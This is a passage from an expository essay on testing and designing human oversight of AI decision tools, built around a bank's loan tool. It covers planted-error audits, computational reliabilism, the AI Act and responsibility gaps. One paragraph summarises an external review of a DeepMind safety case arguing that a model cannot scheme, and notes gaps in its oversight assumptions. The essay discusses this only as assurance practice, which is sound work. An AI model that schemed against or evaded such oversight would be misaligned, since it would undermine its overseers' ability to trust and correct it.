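A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the catch rate is probably between about 37% and 63%. If there are 300 errors a day, the reviewers could be leaving 111 to 189 of them uncorrected. The bank would need 240 planted errors to make the interval half as wide.

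To show that the reviewers' catch rate is very high, the bank can test whether they catch many errors in a row without a miss. A team that catches exactly 95% of errors has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row. So if the reviewers catch all 59, the bank can say with 95% confidence that their catch rate is above 95%.

This test is hard to pass, since even reviewers who catch 99% of errors would catch all 59 planted ones only about 55% of the time. The bank could allow one miss, but it would then need 93 planted errors for the same level of confidence. It should decide how many misses to allow before it starts testing. If it repeats the test until somebody passes, it will eventually certify a team that was merely lucky.

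Someone has to recheck the overrides to measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, because planted errors do not measure this. Review changes an outcome only when a reviewer overturns a decision, so it reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are justified. In the earlier example of a tool that errs in 5% of cases, the reviewer overturned 440 decisions a day, and 250 of those decisions (57%) were wrong. An auditor who found this by rechecking one day's overrides could estimate the justified share at between 52% and 61% and conclude that the review was reducing errors. With a tool that errs in 2% of cases, only 100 of 296 overrides (34%) would be justified, and the review would increase the number of errors.

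Rechecking 440 overrides takes much less work than rechecking 10,000 outputs, but it reveals nothing about the errors the reviewer missed, so the bank needs both tests.

### Why a good result can mislead

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the errors the system makes. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of figures that violated the definitions on the screen. If loan reviewers perform the same way and the bank plants equal numbers of misread figures and misapplied definitions, it would measure a catch rate of about 57%. But if 80% of the tool's real errors are misapplied definitions, the true rate would be about 41%.

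The bank can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that earlier audits found and reporting a separate catch rate for each type. But it cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered. If auditors and reviewers both miss very good forgeries, for example, the test will not include forgeries of that quality either.

Planting too many errors at once also distorts the result, because people look harder when errors are common. With 63 reviewers, each handles about 160 applications a day, and the tool gets about five of them wrong. If 60 of one reviewer's 160 cases were planted errors, about two in five decisions would be wrong. Planting one error per reviewer per day would barely change the work. The bank would have a result for the whole team in a day, but a result for any one reviewer would take about three months.

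Reviewers will probably find out that the bank plants errors, so it may as well tell them. The test can still work if the bank keeps planting errors indefinitely and at unpredictable times, because any extra alertness then becomes part of how reviewers normally work. A test limited to one announced fortnight would only show how well they work when they know they are being watched.

The measurement is unreliable if reviewers can recognise the planted cases, perhaps because fictional applicants have no earlier correspondence on file. Reviewers could then catch the planted errors and skim everything else. To check for this, the bank can audit some decisions that reviewers confirmed. If the tool errs in 3% of cases and reviewers really catch 90% of the errors, about 3 in 1,000 confirmed decisions should be wrong. If the auditor finds 20 in 1,000, the planted errors were probably too easy or too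 obvious.

Reviewers who fear a bad score may also start overturning anything that looks slightly odd. They would catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions, which is another reason to keep checking overrides during the test.

### What to do when the test fails

The bank should first find out why reviewers missed the errors. If its records show that they never opened the payslip, they may have had too little time or stopped paying attention. If they opened it and still missed a wrong figure, the screen or the training may be at fault. If they noticed the error but confirmed the decision, the bank should ask whether they felt free to object. The EDPS similarly recommends looking for causes in the organisation and the design instead of blaming whoever was on duty.

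The remedy depends on the cause and might be a smaller caseload, a clearer screen or a different bonus scheme. After the change, the bank has to test again with new planted errors, because staff may remember the old ones and score better without having improved at finding errors.

If reviewers still miss too many errors, the bank can give them an easier task, such as checking only the income figure or only the cases the tool marks as doubtful. It can also stop using the tool for the kinds of applicants it often gets wrong, or move some staff from checking individual decisions to looking for patterns. It should not keep a failed review simply to reassure customers or regulators.

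For some systems, none of this will be enough. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that nobody should deploy an AI application in its current form if oversight cannot prevent the biases found in it. A bank whose reviewers fail the test can still use the loan tool responsibly if the tool is reliable enough without them, but the bank then needs evidence of this that does not depend on the reviewers.

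## Judging a system reliable by how it was made

A bank whose reviewers miss most errors needs some other reason to believe the loan tool's outputs. Some philosophers argue that people must be able to see how a system computed its output. Others argue that it is enough for the system to be reliable, and they look for signs of reliability in how people built, tested and used it. A developer would have to disclose the tool's inner workings on the first view, and evidence about its development and track record on the second.

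### Seeing how an output came about

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that matters for judging its result. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) starts from this definition. Opacity in this sense depends on the person, so the loan tool is more opaque to an applicant than to the engineers who built it.

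In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that some opacity affects everyone. If engineers paused a complex self-learning system halfway through a calculation, they could not explain its current state, reconstruct the previous one or predict the next. Durán and Jongsma distinguish this from opacity that arises because a company keeps its methods secret or because the audience lacks technical training. Disclosure can end secrecy, and experts can read a design on behalf of people who can't, but a huge network is still too large for a person to follow after a company publishes it.

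Supporters of transparency try to make at least part of the process visible. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines their position roughly as the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone shows, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reason to think the algorithm really did reach it that way.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes a program that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. The result looked suspicious because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. A second program measured how much each fact about him had influenced the result. His marital status, relationship and education had the most influence, not his ethnicity or country of origin. This is useful for anyone worried about discrimination,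 but it doesn't show that the man's income was low.

The explanation comes from another program, and Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should trust that program. It may leave out important variables or, as Durán and Pozzi add, produce reports that suit a bank's interests. Checking it with a third program raises the same question about the third.

This objection is weaker against systems simple enough to read directly, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for sensitive uses such as medicine. Durán and Jongsma reply that giving up complex systems might defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends on the task. The bank's lending rules are fixed, so a programmer could write them so that anyone at the bank can check them, and use a neural network only to read the payslips. Staff could then trace a refusal to an income figure of €1,800, but they still could not tell how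 the network got that figure from a payslip that shows €2,800.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators.

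A reliable algorithm must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, so a good record is not quite enough. Durán compares trust in an algorithm to trust in a microscope. People rely on a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, trained observers know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what those observers report.

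He sorts the indicators into three types. The examples in the last column apply them to the loan tool.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example for the loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, design choices, testing, error rates and maintenance | The developer tests the tool on payslips from employers that were absent from the training data |
| Scientific practice | Whether the system uses sound concepts and expert knowledge of its subject | Payroll experts check how the tool defines "regular income" for people with bonuses or seasonal work |
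| Social assessment | Whether the relevant communities test, debate and accept the system and its outputs | Outside researchers repeat the developer's tests, and consumer groups challenge the results |

Durán argues that good technical performance is necessary but never sufficient. He cites a neural network that predicted the risks of patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care that patients received, while physicians assumed that the network compared patients under the same standard of care. A physician who gave an asthmatic less care because of the low rating could do serious harm.

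The third type of indicator can reveal limits that the first two do not. The drug-discovery system BenevolentAI, which drew on a large body of biomedical research, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses such as herpes. The team that suggested the drug accepted the warning and advised caution for those patients.

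Durán does not explain how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Durán and Pozzi also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators available may have too much influence on the verdict. A developer creates this problem by publishing only one impressive test score.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Durán and Jongsma would count information about a system's inner workings as one more indicator of reliability, alongside the external ones.

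### Why 0.95 was not enough

Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network used only facial traits, such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes.

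The network scored 0.954 for area under the curve. This means that a randomly chosen "criminal" photo would get a higher criminality score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time, not that the network was right about 95% of the time, as Durán reads it. To check that the network had not just memorised the photos, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photos. Wu and Zhang went further and announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

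Durán gives several reasons not to believe Wu and Zhang. Researchers can raise a model's score through their choice of data and settings. A model can also predict well and still be wrong about how the world works, as Ptolemy's astronomy was. Above all, who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and psychology, and the network had no connection to research on any of these. It found a difference between two sets of photos, but Wu and Zhang had no grounds for calling that difference criminality.

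Even if the network did classify 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else correctly, most of the people it flagged could be wrongly flagged. If 1% of the population were criminals, then among 10,000 people it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals.

The example doesn't settle the dispute with supporters of transparency, because they can reject the network too. As Durán acknowledges, they could point out that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime.

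It also exposes a difficulty in Durán's definition. If the network were right about 95% of new faces, it would give true outputs most of the time, yet Durán would still deny that anyone was justified in believing them. Someone who cares only about the rate of true outputs would disagree. The indicators are easier to defend as evidence about that rate. Nothing known about crime gives reason to expect the network's score to hold up on other photos, so the score alone is weak evidence of how the network would perform on them.

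The loan tool's 97% accuracy in testing could have the same weakness. Suppose most applicants with adequate incomes in the test set work for large employers, whose payslips share a layout. The tool could score well by recognising the layout instead of reading the income. It would then fail when a well-paid employee of a small firm applied, and nobody could have predicted that from the 97% score.

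### A reliable output does not settle what to do

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a physician to act on a system's output. A physician needs good reason to believe a diagnosis before treating a patient. A reliable system can supply that reason, but the physician must still decide what to do about the diagnosis.

They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm's output and want to put safety first. A more accurate algorithm would reduce the risks of treating babies unnecessarily and of treating an infection too late, but it would not determine how to balance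 them.

Patients may also disagree with a system's priorities. A system that ranks treatments by how much they extend life is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to stay involved in medical decisions even when the system is reliable. This argument for human judgment about values doesn't depend on physicians being good at catching the system's errors.

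The argument applies more to the people who write the bank's lending rules than to routine lending, where those fixed rules leave little to decide once the income figure is reliable. The people who write the rules must decide how much risk the bank should accept and whether it should treat seasonal workers differently, and they can't determine either from an income figure.

### Which cases count, and which errors

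Suppose 200 of the loan tool's 300 daily errors affect the 500 seasonal workers who apply each day. The tool is then right in 97% of all cases, but in only 60% of seasonal workers' cases and 98.9% of other applicants' cases. Durán's definition doesn't specify which the bank should rely on when the tool refuses a seasonal worker, the 97% or the 60%. The rate for the narrower group is clearly the better guide here, but a group can always be narrowed further, until it contains too few cases to measure the tool's accuracy.

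Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in some settings but not others. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was reportedly successful in the United States, though he notes that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. A developer's claim of reliability therefore means little unless the developer specifies which users, places and types of case it covers.

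"Most of the time" is also too vague for serious decisions. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required rate of correct results should rise with the stakes. They borrow an example from the theory of knowledge, in which someone drives past a crowded bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. That memory is good enough if missing the deposit would mean a small fine, but if missing it would be disastrous, the person should check the opening hours. Similarly, police who use a robot to map radiation need a far higher rate than people using a system for low-stakes work.

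Humphreys raises a different objection, that a few egregious errors can undermine a system's claim to reliability, however rare they are. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) defends his approach against this objection. The objection is reasonable because one extreme error can reveal a missing safeguard. If the loan tool once reads a monthly income of €2,400 as €240,000 and approves the loan, the bank learns that nothing in the tool checks for absurd figures. A developer should therefore report the system's worst errors as well as its error rate.

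### Who can vouch for the indicators

A loan applicant can't judge whether the developer chose suitable test data, and the bank's reviewer probably can't either. Schmidt and Blatt think that computational reliabilism has to take account of such people, because people form beliefs from a system's outputs. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

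They propose dividing the work of judging reliability. Certifiers, institutions with the necessary expertise, would examine the system against recognised standards, and everyone else could rely on their findings. The certifiers would also have to check the training of the people who use the system. The police officer with the radiation robot, for example, needs to know that its map works for solid objects but may be misleading in a contaminated laboratory.

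To judge a system's reliability by how it was made, certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model" from the developer. It lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the crucial design choices, the problems the developer expects in particular uses, and the steps taken to reduce them. Drawing on Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), Schmidt and Blatt argue that an assessor needs some basic knowledge of a system's inner workings to know where errors could come from, which is a partial concession to supporters of transparency.

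Schmidt and Blatt argue that certifiers can be trusted because expert communities constantly scrutinise them and free speech in liberal democracies allows critics to expose misconduct. They are answering the objection that certification repeats the problem with explanations, since somebody has to vouch for the certifier. Their argument is a good reason to trust certifiers whom critics do scrutinise, but a poor one if the certifier's reports are secret or the developer can shop around for a lenient certifier. A bank could reasonably ask how often a certifier has rejected a system.

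### Counting the reviewer as part of the system

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to a person and an AI system working together. A third party, such as a patient or regulator, is justified in believing their joint output if the whole arrangement is reliable. One indicator of this reliability is complementarity, also called synergy, which means that the two together do better than either would alone.

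Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because nobody can improve on a perfect system. Nor is it sufficient, because a tool and a reviewer that are each wrong in 40% of cases could achieve it by being wrong in 35% together. It also describes past cases, so a reviewer cannot use it to decide whether to accept the current output. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make it a compliance target. Many arrangements would not achieve it anyway, since human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

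Ferrario and colleagues also ask whether the improvement is worth its cost. They subtract the cost of the interaction from the gain:

net gain = gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement that the organisation requires for each unit of cost. In the earlier example of a tool that errs in 5% of cases, reviewing all 10,000 applications prevented 60 wrong decisions in 500 hours, or 0.12 per hour. Reviewing only the 1,000 doubtful ones prevented 110 in 50 hours, or 2.2 per hour. If the bank requires reviews to prevent at least one wrong decision per hour, only the selective review passes. These figures measure complementarity only if staff working alone would make more errors than the tool. The choice of λ is a judgment about priorities, so Ferrario and colleagues want organisations to report and justify it.

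### Indicators that outsiders cannot inspect

In Goldman's original theory, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. This does little to help a bank choose between two loan tools. Suppose both developers report 97% accuracy, but one tested its tool carefully on new data and the other tested its tool on the data used to train it. The first tool has a genuine indicator of reliability, but if neither developer lets anyone see its tests, the bank has no more reason to believe the first claim than the second.

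An indicator can therefore support an outsider's belief only if the outsider can inspect it or rely on someone independent who has. For example, a certifier might examine the full test data while an applicant sees only the certifier's conclusion. Proposals for design publicity, which would make a system's goals, design and supporting evidence public, are also based on outsiders' need for reasons they can assess.

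In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case published by Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewers could not find the records of hazards and safety requirements that they would expect in other safety-critical industries, and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind lacked these records or had not published them. They recommend that developers who must keep evidence confidential at least state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

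### Testing the product and checking the process

Barrett and colleagues also argue that testing a product cannot replace assurance about the process and organisation behind it. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, they point out, product tests alone are never considered sufficient. They describe four ways in which a case based only on tests can fail:

- The developer changes the system after testing it, so the results describe an older version. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.
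- The tests themselves are faulty, and nobody independent has checked them.
- Commercial pressure leads the organisation to weaken its safety controls, and nobody has the authority to stop it.
- The staff who run the tests lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems.

All four apply to the loan tool. A 97% score from March gives the bank little evidence about a version the developer released in June, unless the developer repeats its tests after every change.

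How much process evidence matters depends on what tests can measure. Barrett and colleagues write that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this through testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure, by the rule of thumb for audits without errors. An error rate of 3% is much easier to measure, so tests can provide most of the evidence for the loan tool. Process evidence mainly helps the bank judge whether the result will hold for new versions. It can't replace the tests, since a careful team can still build a poor tool.

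Barrett and colleagues are equally critical of safety arguments that rely on unspecified human oversight. The safety case assumed that people would oversee the AI at least as well as companies oversee their employees, but it did not say who would review the AI's work, who could stop it or how quickly. If the loan tool's developer cites the bank's reviewer as a reason to consider the tool safe, it should have to say what the reviewer will check, how much time they will have and what power they will have to intervene. It should also have to provide evidence that reviewers working under those conditions catch the errors.

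## What developers must design in, and who answers for missed errors

Since reviewers miss many errors, the developer has to design the loan tool to prevent most of them. The developer also has to decide which errors matter most, because a change that reduces wrongful refusals may increase wrongful approvals. Under an obligation of ethical design, the developer must make these choices deliberately and state them as testable requirements.

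### From a value to a testable requirement

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers using this method work out which values are at stake, study how the people affected understand those values, and examine how technical choices support or undermine them. The method also covers indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects but who never operate it. For the loan tool, these are the applicants. A developer that interviewed only bank staff might never learn that many seasonal workers have several short payslips from different employers.

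In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel explains how to turn a value into something an engineer can test. He arranges values, norms and design requirements in a hierarchy. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum floor area per hen. Each lower level makes the one above it more specific and exists for its sake, so anyone can ask whether that floor area gives a hen enough space.

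For the loan tool, one branch of the hierarchy might be:

- Value: non-discrimination.
- Norm: applicants who qualify for a loan should not face a higher risk of wrongful refusal because of their ethnic origin.
- Requirement: among qualified applicants, the wrongful refusal rates of any two ethnic groups differ by no more than one percentage point.

Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 60% of applicants in both groups qualify. The tool wrongly refuses 108 of the 5,400 qualified majority applicants (2%) and 36 of the 600 qualified minority applicants (6%). It also wrongly approves 156 people. With 300 errors in total, the tool is right in 97% of cases, but it fails the requirement because the two groups' wrongful refusal rates differ by four percentage points.

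The requirement falls short of the norm in two ways. First, the developer could close most of the gap by wrongly refusing 5% of qualified majority applicants, which would help nobody, so the requirement also needs a ceiling, such as a wrongful refusal rate of at most 3% in every group. Second, it counts errors against the bank's own lending rules. If those rules require two years with one employer, most seasonal workers don't qualify, and the tool is "correct" to refuse them. The rule may still discriminate indirectly, and only the bank can change it.

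The developer also has to specify how many cases to check. Suppose an auditor examines n qualified applicants in each group and finds wrongful refusal rates of 1.5% and 2.5%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / n + 0.025 × 0.975 / n)

With 1,000 applicants in each group, this is about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the limit. With 10,000 in each group, it is about 0.4 points, but the bank would need about 17 days to get that many qualified minority applicants.

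Nobody can deduce a limit of one percentage point from the value of non-discrimination. Van de Poel accepts that every step down the hierarchy takes judgment. The hierarchy is useful because it shows where the developer made each judgment, so a critic can dispute the number without disputing the value.

### When requirements conflict

The quickest way to reduce the gap may be to resolve uncertain payslip readings in the applicant's favor. Suppose this lowers wrongful refusals to 81 in the majority (1.5%) and 15 in the minority (2.5%). The tool then meets the limit, but it also approves 70 more people who do not qualify. Wrong decisions rise from 300 to 322, and accuracy falls from 97% to 96.8%. If the developer has promised the bank 97% accuracy, it cannot keep both promises this way.

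The two kinds of error also harm people differently, since a wrongful refusal denies someone a loan they should have had, while a wrongful approval can leave someone with a debt they cannot repay. The best solution is probably to train the tool on more payslips from seasonal workers, which could reduce both kinds of error. Until the developer does that, the bank could have staff read the income figure on unfamiliar payslips, a narrow task they have a reasonable chance of doing well.

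The requirement also conflicts with privacy. Measuring the gap requires knowing applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR classes as sensitive data and generally forbids organisations to process. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex) added an exception in Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

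Article 4a gives deployers a similar permission, so the bank could run the test itself. But no one may pass on sensitive data held under this exception. The bank could tell the developer that the gap is four points but could not share the records behind that figure, so the developer would have to find the cause by other means.

### The AI Act's design duties

The AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems. The table summarises five of the Act's articles, using Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

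| Article | What the developer must do | Example for the loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Plan for a bank whose staff confirm refusals unread |
| 10: data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine them for bias, and identify gaps | Check whether the training data contain enough seasonal workers' payslips |
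| 12: record-keeping | Build in automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system | Record each income figure, decision and override |
| 15: accuracy and robustness | Achieve appropriate accuracy, and make the system resilient to errors and attacks | Test the tool on blurred and forged payslips |
| 17: quality management | Set down in writing how the company designs, tests and monitors systems, and who is responsible | Name the manager who must approve each new version |

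None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups. Article 9 requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The developer must therefore set the pass mark before seeing the results, but it chooses the mark itself and initially decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer of a loan tool allowed a ten-point gap between groups, it would have a testable requirement, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that ten points was inappropriate for that kind of tool.

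Article 10 also covers the assumptions behind the data, including what the data are supposed to measure. A developer that trains the tool on loan officers' past decisions assumes that those decisions were right. A tool that copied the officers' mistakes could score well on a test set that contained the same mistakes.

A similar problem can arise after the sale if a system keeps learning. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the loan tool learns from decisions that reviewers have confirmed, and the reviewers catch only 15 of its 300 daily errors. Each day, the other 285 would enter the training data as correct decisions and make the tool worse.

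The duties under Article 17 depend on the developer's size, but even a small company's systems must comply with the Act. If the bank built the tool itself, following the governance rules in EU financial law would satisfy most of Article 17. The bank would still need the procedures the Act requires for managing risk, monitoring the tool after release and reporting serious incidents.

A developer that builds a high-risk system on another company's general-purpose model remains responsible for compliance but may lack the information to demonstrate it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. If the loan tool reads payslips with a language model bought from another company, for example, its developer may be unable to find out how many payslips were in the model's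 training data.

The amended Act requires the developer and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. This helps only if the supplier is willing to provide enough. Even if it isn't, the developer can use its own payslips to test the supplier's model, and for the loan tool those tests matter more than a description of the training data.

### What the standards add

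Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. In July 2026, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published the first one for high-risk systems, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took legal effect, after the EU published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

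This reference makes EN 18286 a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the law presumes that a developer who follows a harmonised standard complies with the Act, but only for the requirements the standard covers. A developer could have an excellent written procedure for testing bias and still sell a tool with a four-point gap, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

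Two international standards address the problem in different ways. IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, guides a team designing a particular system. The team describes how people will use the system, asks stakeholders which values it affects, ranks those values and derives "ethical value requirements" from them. It then traces each requirement into the design. This process resembles van de Poel's hierarchy, and a team following the standard would have to record how it got from non-discrimination to one percentage point.

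ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to the whole organisation. It requires policies, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it, which helps a bank choose between suppliers. But the certificate covers only the company's management system, so a certified company may still have a product with no fairness limit.

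Neither standard sets the limit, and neither gives a developer the presumption of compliance that EN 18286 does. The records from an IEEE 7000 process would be more useful than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for judging the loan tool's fairness, because they concern the tool itself. The certificate is better evidence that the company will keep managing its risks after the sale. The bank should still ask for the test results in either case.

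### Why a log can meet the rule and still fail

Suppose the loan tool's log shows that a refusal appeared on screen at 14:02:07 and that user 17 confirmed it at 14:02:10. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an investigator can't tell from a log like this whether user 17 could have stopped the refusal, even if nobody has tampered with the log and it meets the recording duty in Article 12.

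Janssen argues that a record can establish a legally relevant fact about particular events only if it classifies the events in legally relevant terms and shows the relation between them on which the answer depends. In the loan log, "confirmed" might mean that a person clicked a button or that the software confirmed the refusal after a time limit, so the entry needs a classification. The investigator also has to know whether user 17 had authority at 14:02 to overturn the refusal of a loan of that size, and how long remained before the refusal became final. Both facts have to be linked to this decision.

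The problem is more serious when AI agents work together. In another of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential files about a business deal, and a second sends messages to a trading desk. The log shows that both actions were permitted. If information from the files reached the traders, that would be a breach, but a list of separate actions would not show it, however many actions were recorded.

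Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For a loan tool, it requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not specify that the logs show who reviewed a case or for how long. Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires more. Article 14 is the stronger basis for requiring those details, because a bank cannot show that effective oversight was possible if its records leave out whether anyone could intervene.

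Janssen presents the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Records can be false, and a reviewer with full authority and plenty of time may still miss the error. Janssen plans to test the idea by giving three groups of experts increasingly detailed records of the same cases, but has not reported results. Even without results, the argument is convincing for simple cases like user 17, where the facts are plainly missing from the log. Logs alone also cannot reveal the gap between ethnic groups, because they record what the tool decided but not which decisions were right.

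### Blaming the nearest person

If user 17 confirmed a wrong refusal, the log makes that user easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

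One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots made serious mistakes in handling the plane. Because of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over in an emergency. Elish argues that accounts of such accidents tend to focus on the operator and neglect the system's design.

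In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) describes the opposite danger, that nobody is responsible. He argues that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can sufficiently predict and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. An organisation that fears this gap may create a crumple zone by appointing a reviewer mainly to take the blame.

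For the loan tool, the gap is smaller than Matthias's argument implies. The developer could not predict that the tool would misread a particular payslip, but it could measure how often the tool misreads payslips and for whom. The bank knew, or could have found out, that it was accepting about 300 wrong decisions a day. Both can be responsible for accepting that rate, even if neither could have foreseen the individual error.

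Developers can also foresee that reviewers will miss errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A developer that relies on reviewers to catch errors has little excuse for being surprised by such failures.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

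In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, that do not require a person to approve every output.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Suppose a bank's rules count seasonal earnings as income because seasonal workers deserve an equal chance of a loan. The bank's tool fails the condition if it ignores those earnings, even if a reviewer signs every refusal. It comes closer to meeting the condition, without routine sign-off, if it counts the earnings correctly and passes illegible payslips to a person.

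The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. A head of lending who has studied the test results and can suspend the tool is a much better candidate than a reviewer with three seconds per case and no information about error rates. The bank's 63 reviewers might therefore not satisfy the condition, even though one well-informed manager could.

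The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count when people disagree. The bank may want quick decisions while applicants want careful ones, and a system could respond perfectly to the bank's reasons and still treat applicants badly. A value hierarchy helps because the developer has to record which reasons it put first.

### The warning against scapegoating

Chiodo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their analysis of human-in-the-loop arrangements. They divide failures into five groups: machine, workflow, interface, human, and external pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. A reviewer can directly control only some of the human failures, which also include fatigue and overload.

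They illustrate this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified them, because it could not recognise a person crossing outside a designated place. It predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. Looking away was a real failure, but Uber had also expected someone to stay alert with nothing to do, in a car that gave almost no warning.

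Chiodo and colleagues therefore argue that courts should not place all liability on the person in the loop unless that person acted maliciously or with serious negligence. Even then, they argue, designers should be responsible for building safeguards against such behaviour.

They also describe a trade-off that they call unavoidable. When a person and a system exchange information many times, more of the reasoning behind the result is visible, but it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure. When the person only gives a single approval at the end, their effect on the outcome is clear, but the system's reasoning stays hidden.

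It is probably too strong to say that uncertainty about a reviewer's effect on a decision is unavoidable. If a reviewer answers five questions before the loan tool decides, the bank can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the decision changes. This works less well if the tool is unpredictable or if each answer affects which question comes next. Even a clear causal link doesn't establish blame, so a log showing that user 17's click made the refusal final doesn't prove that user 17 was at fault.

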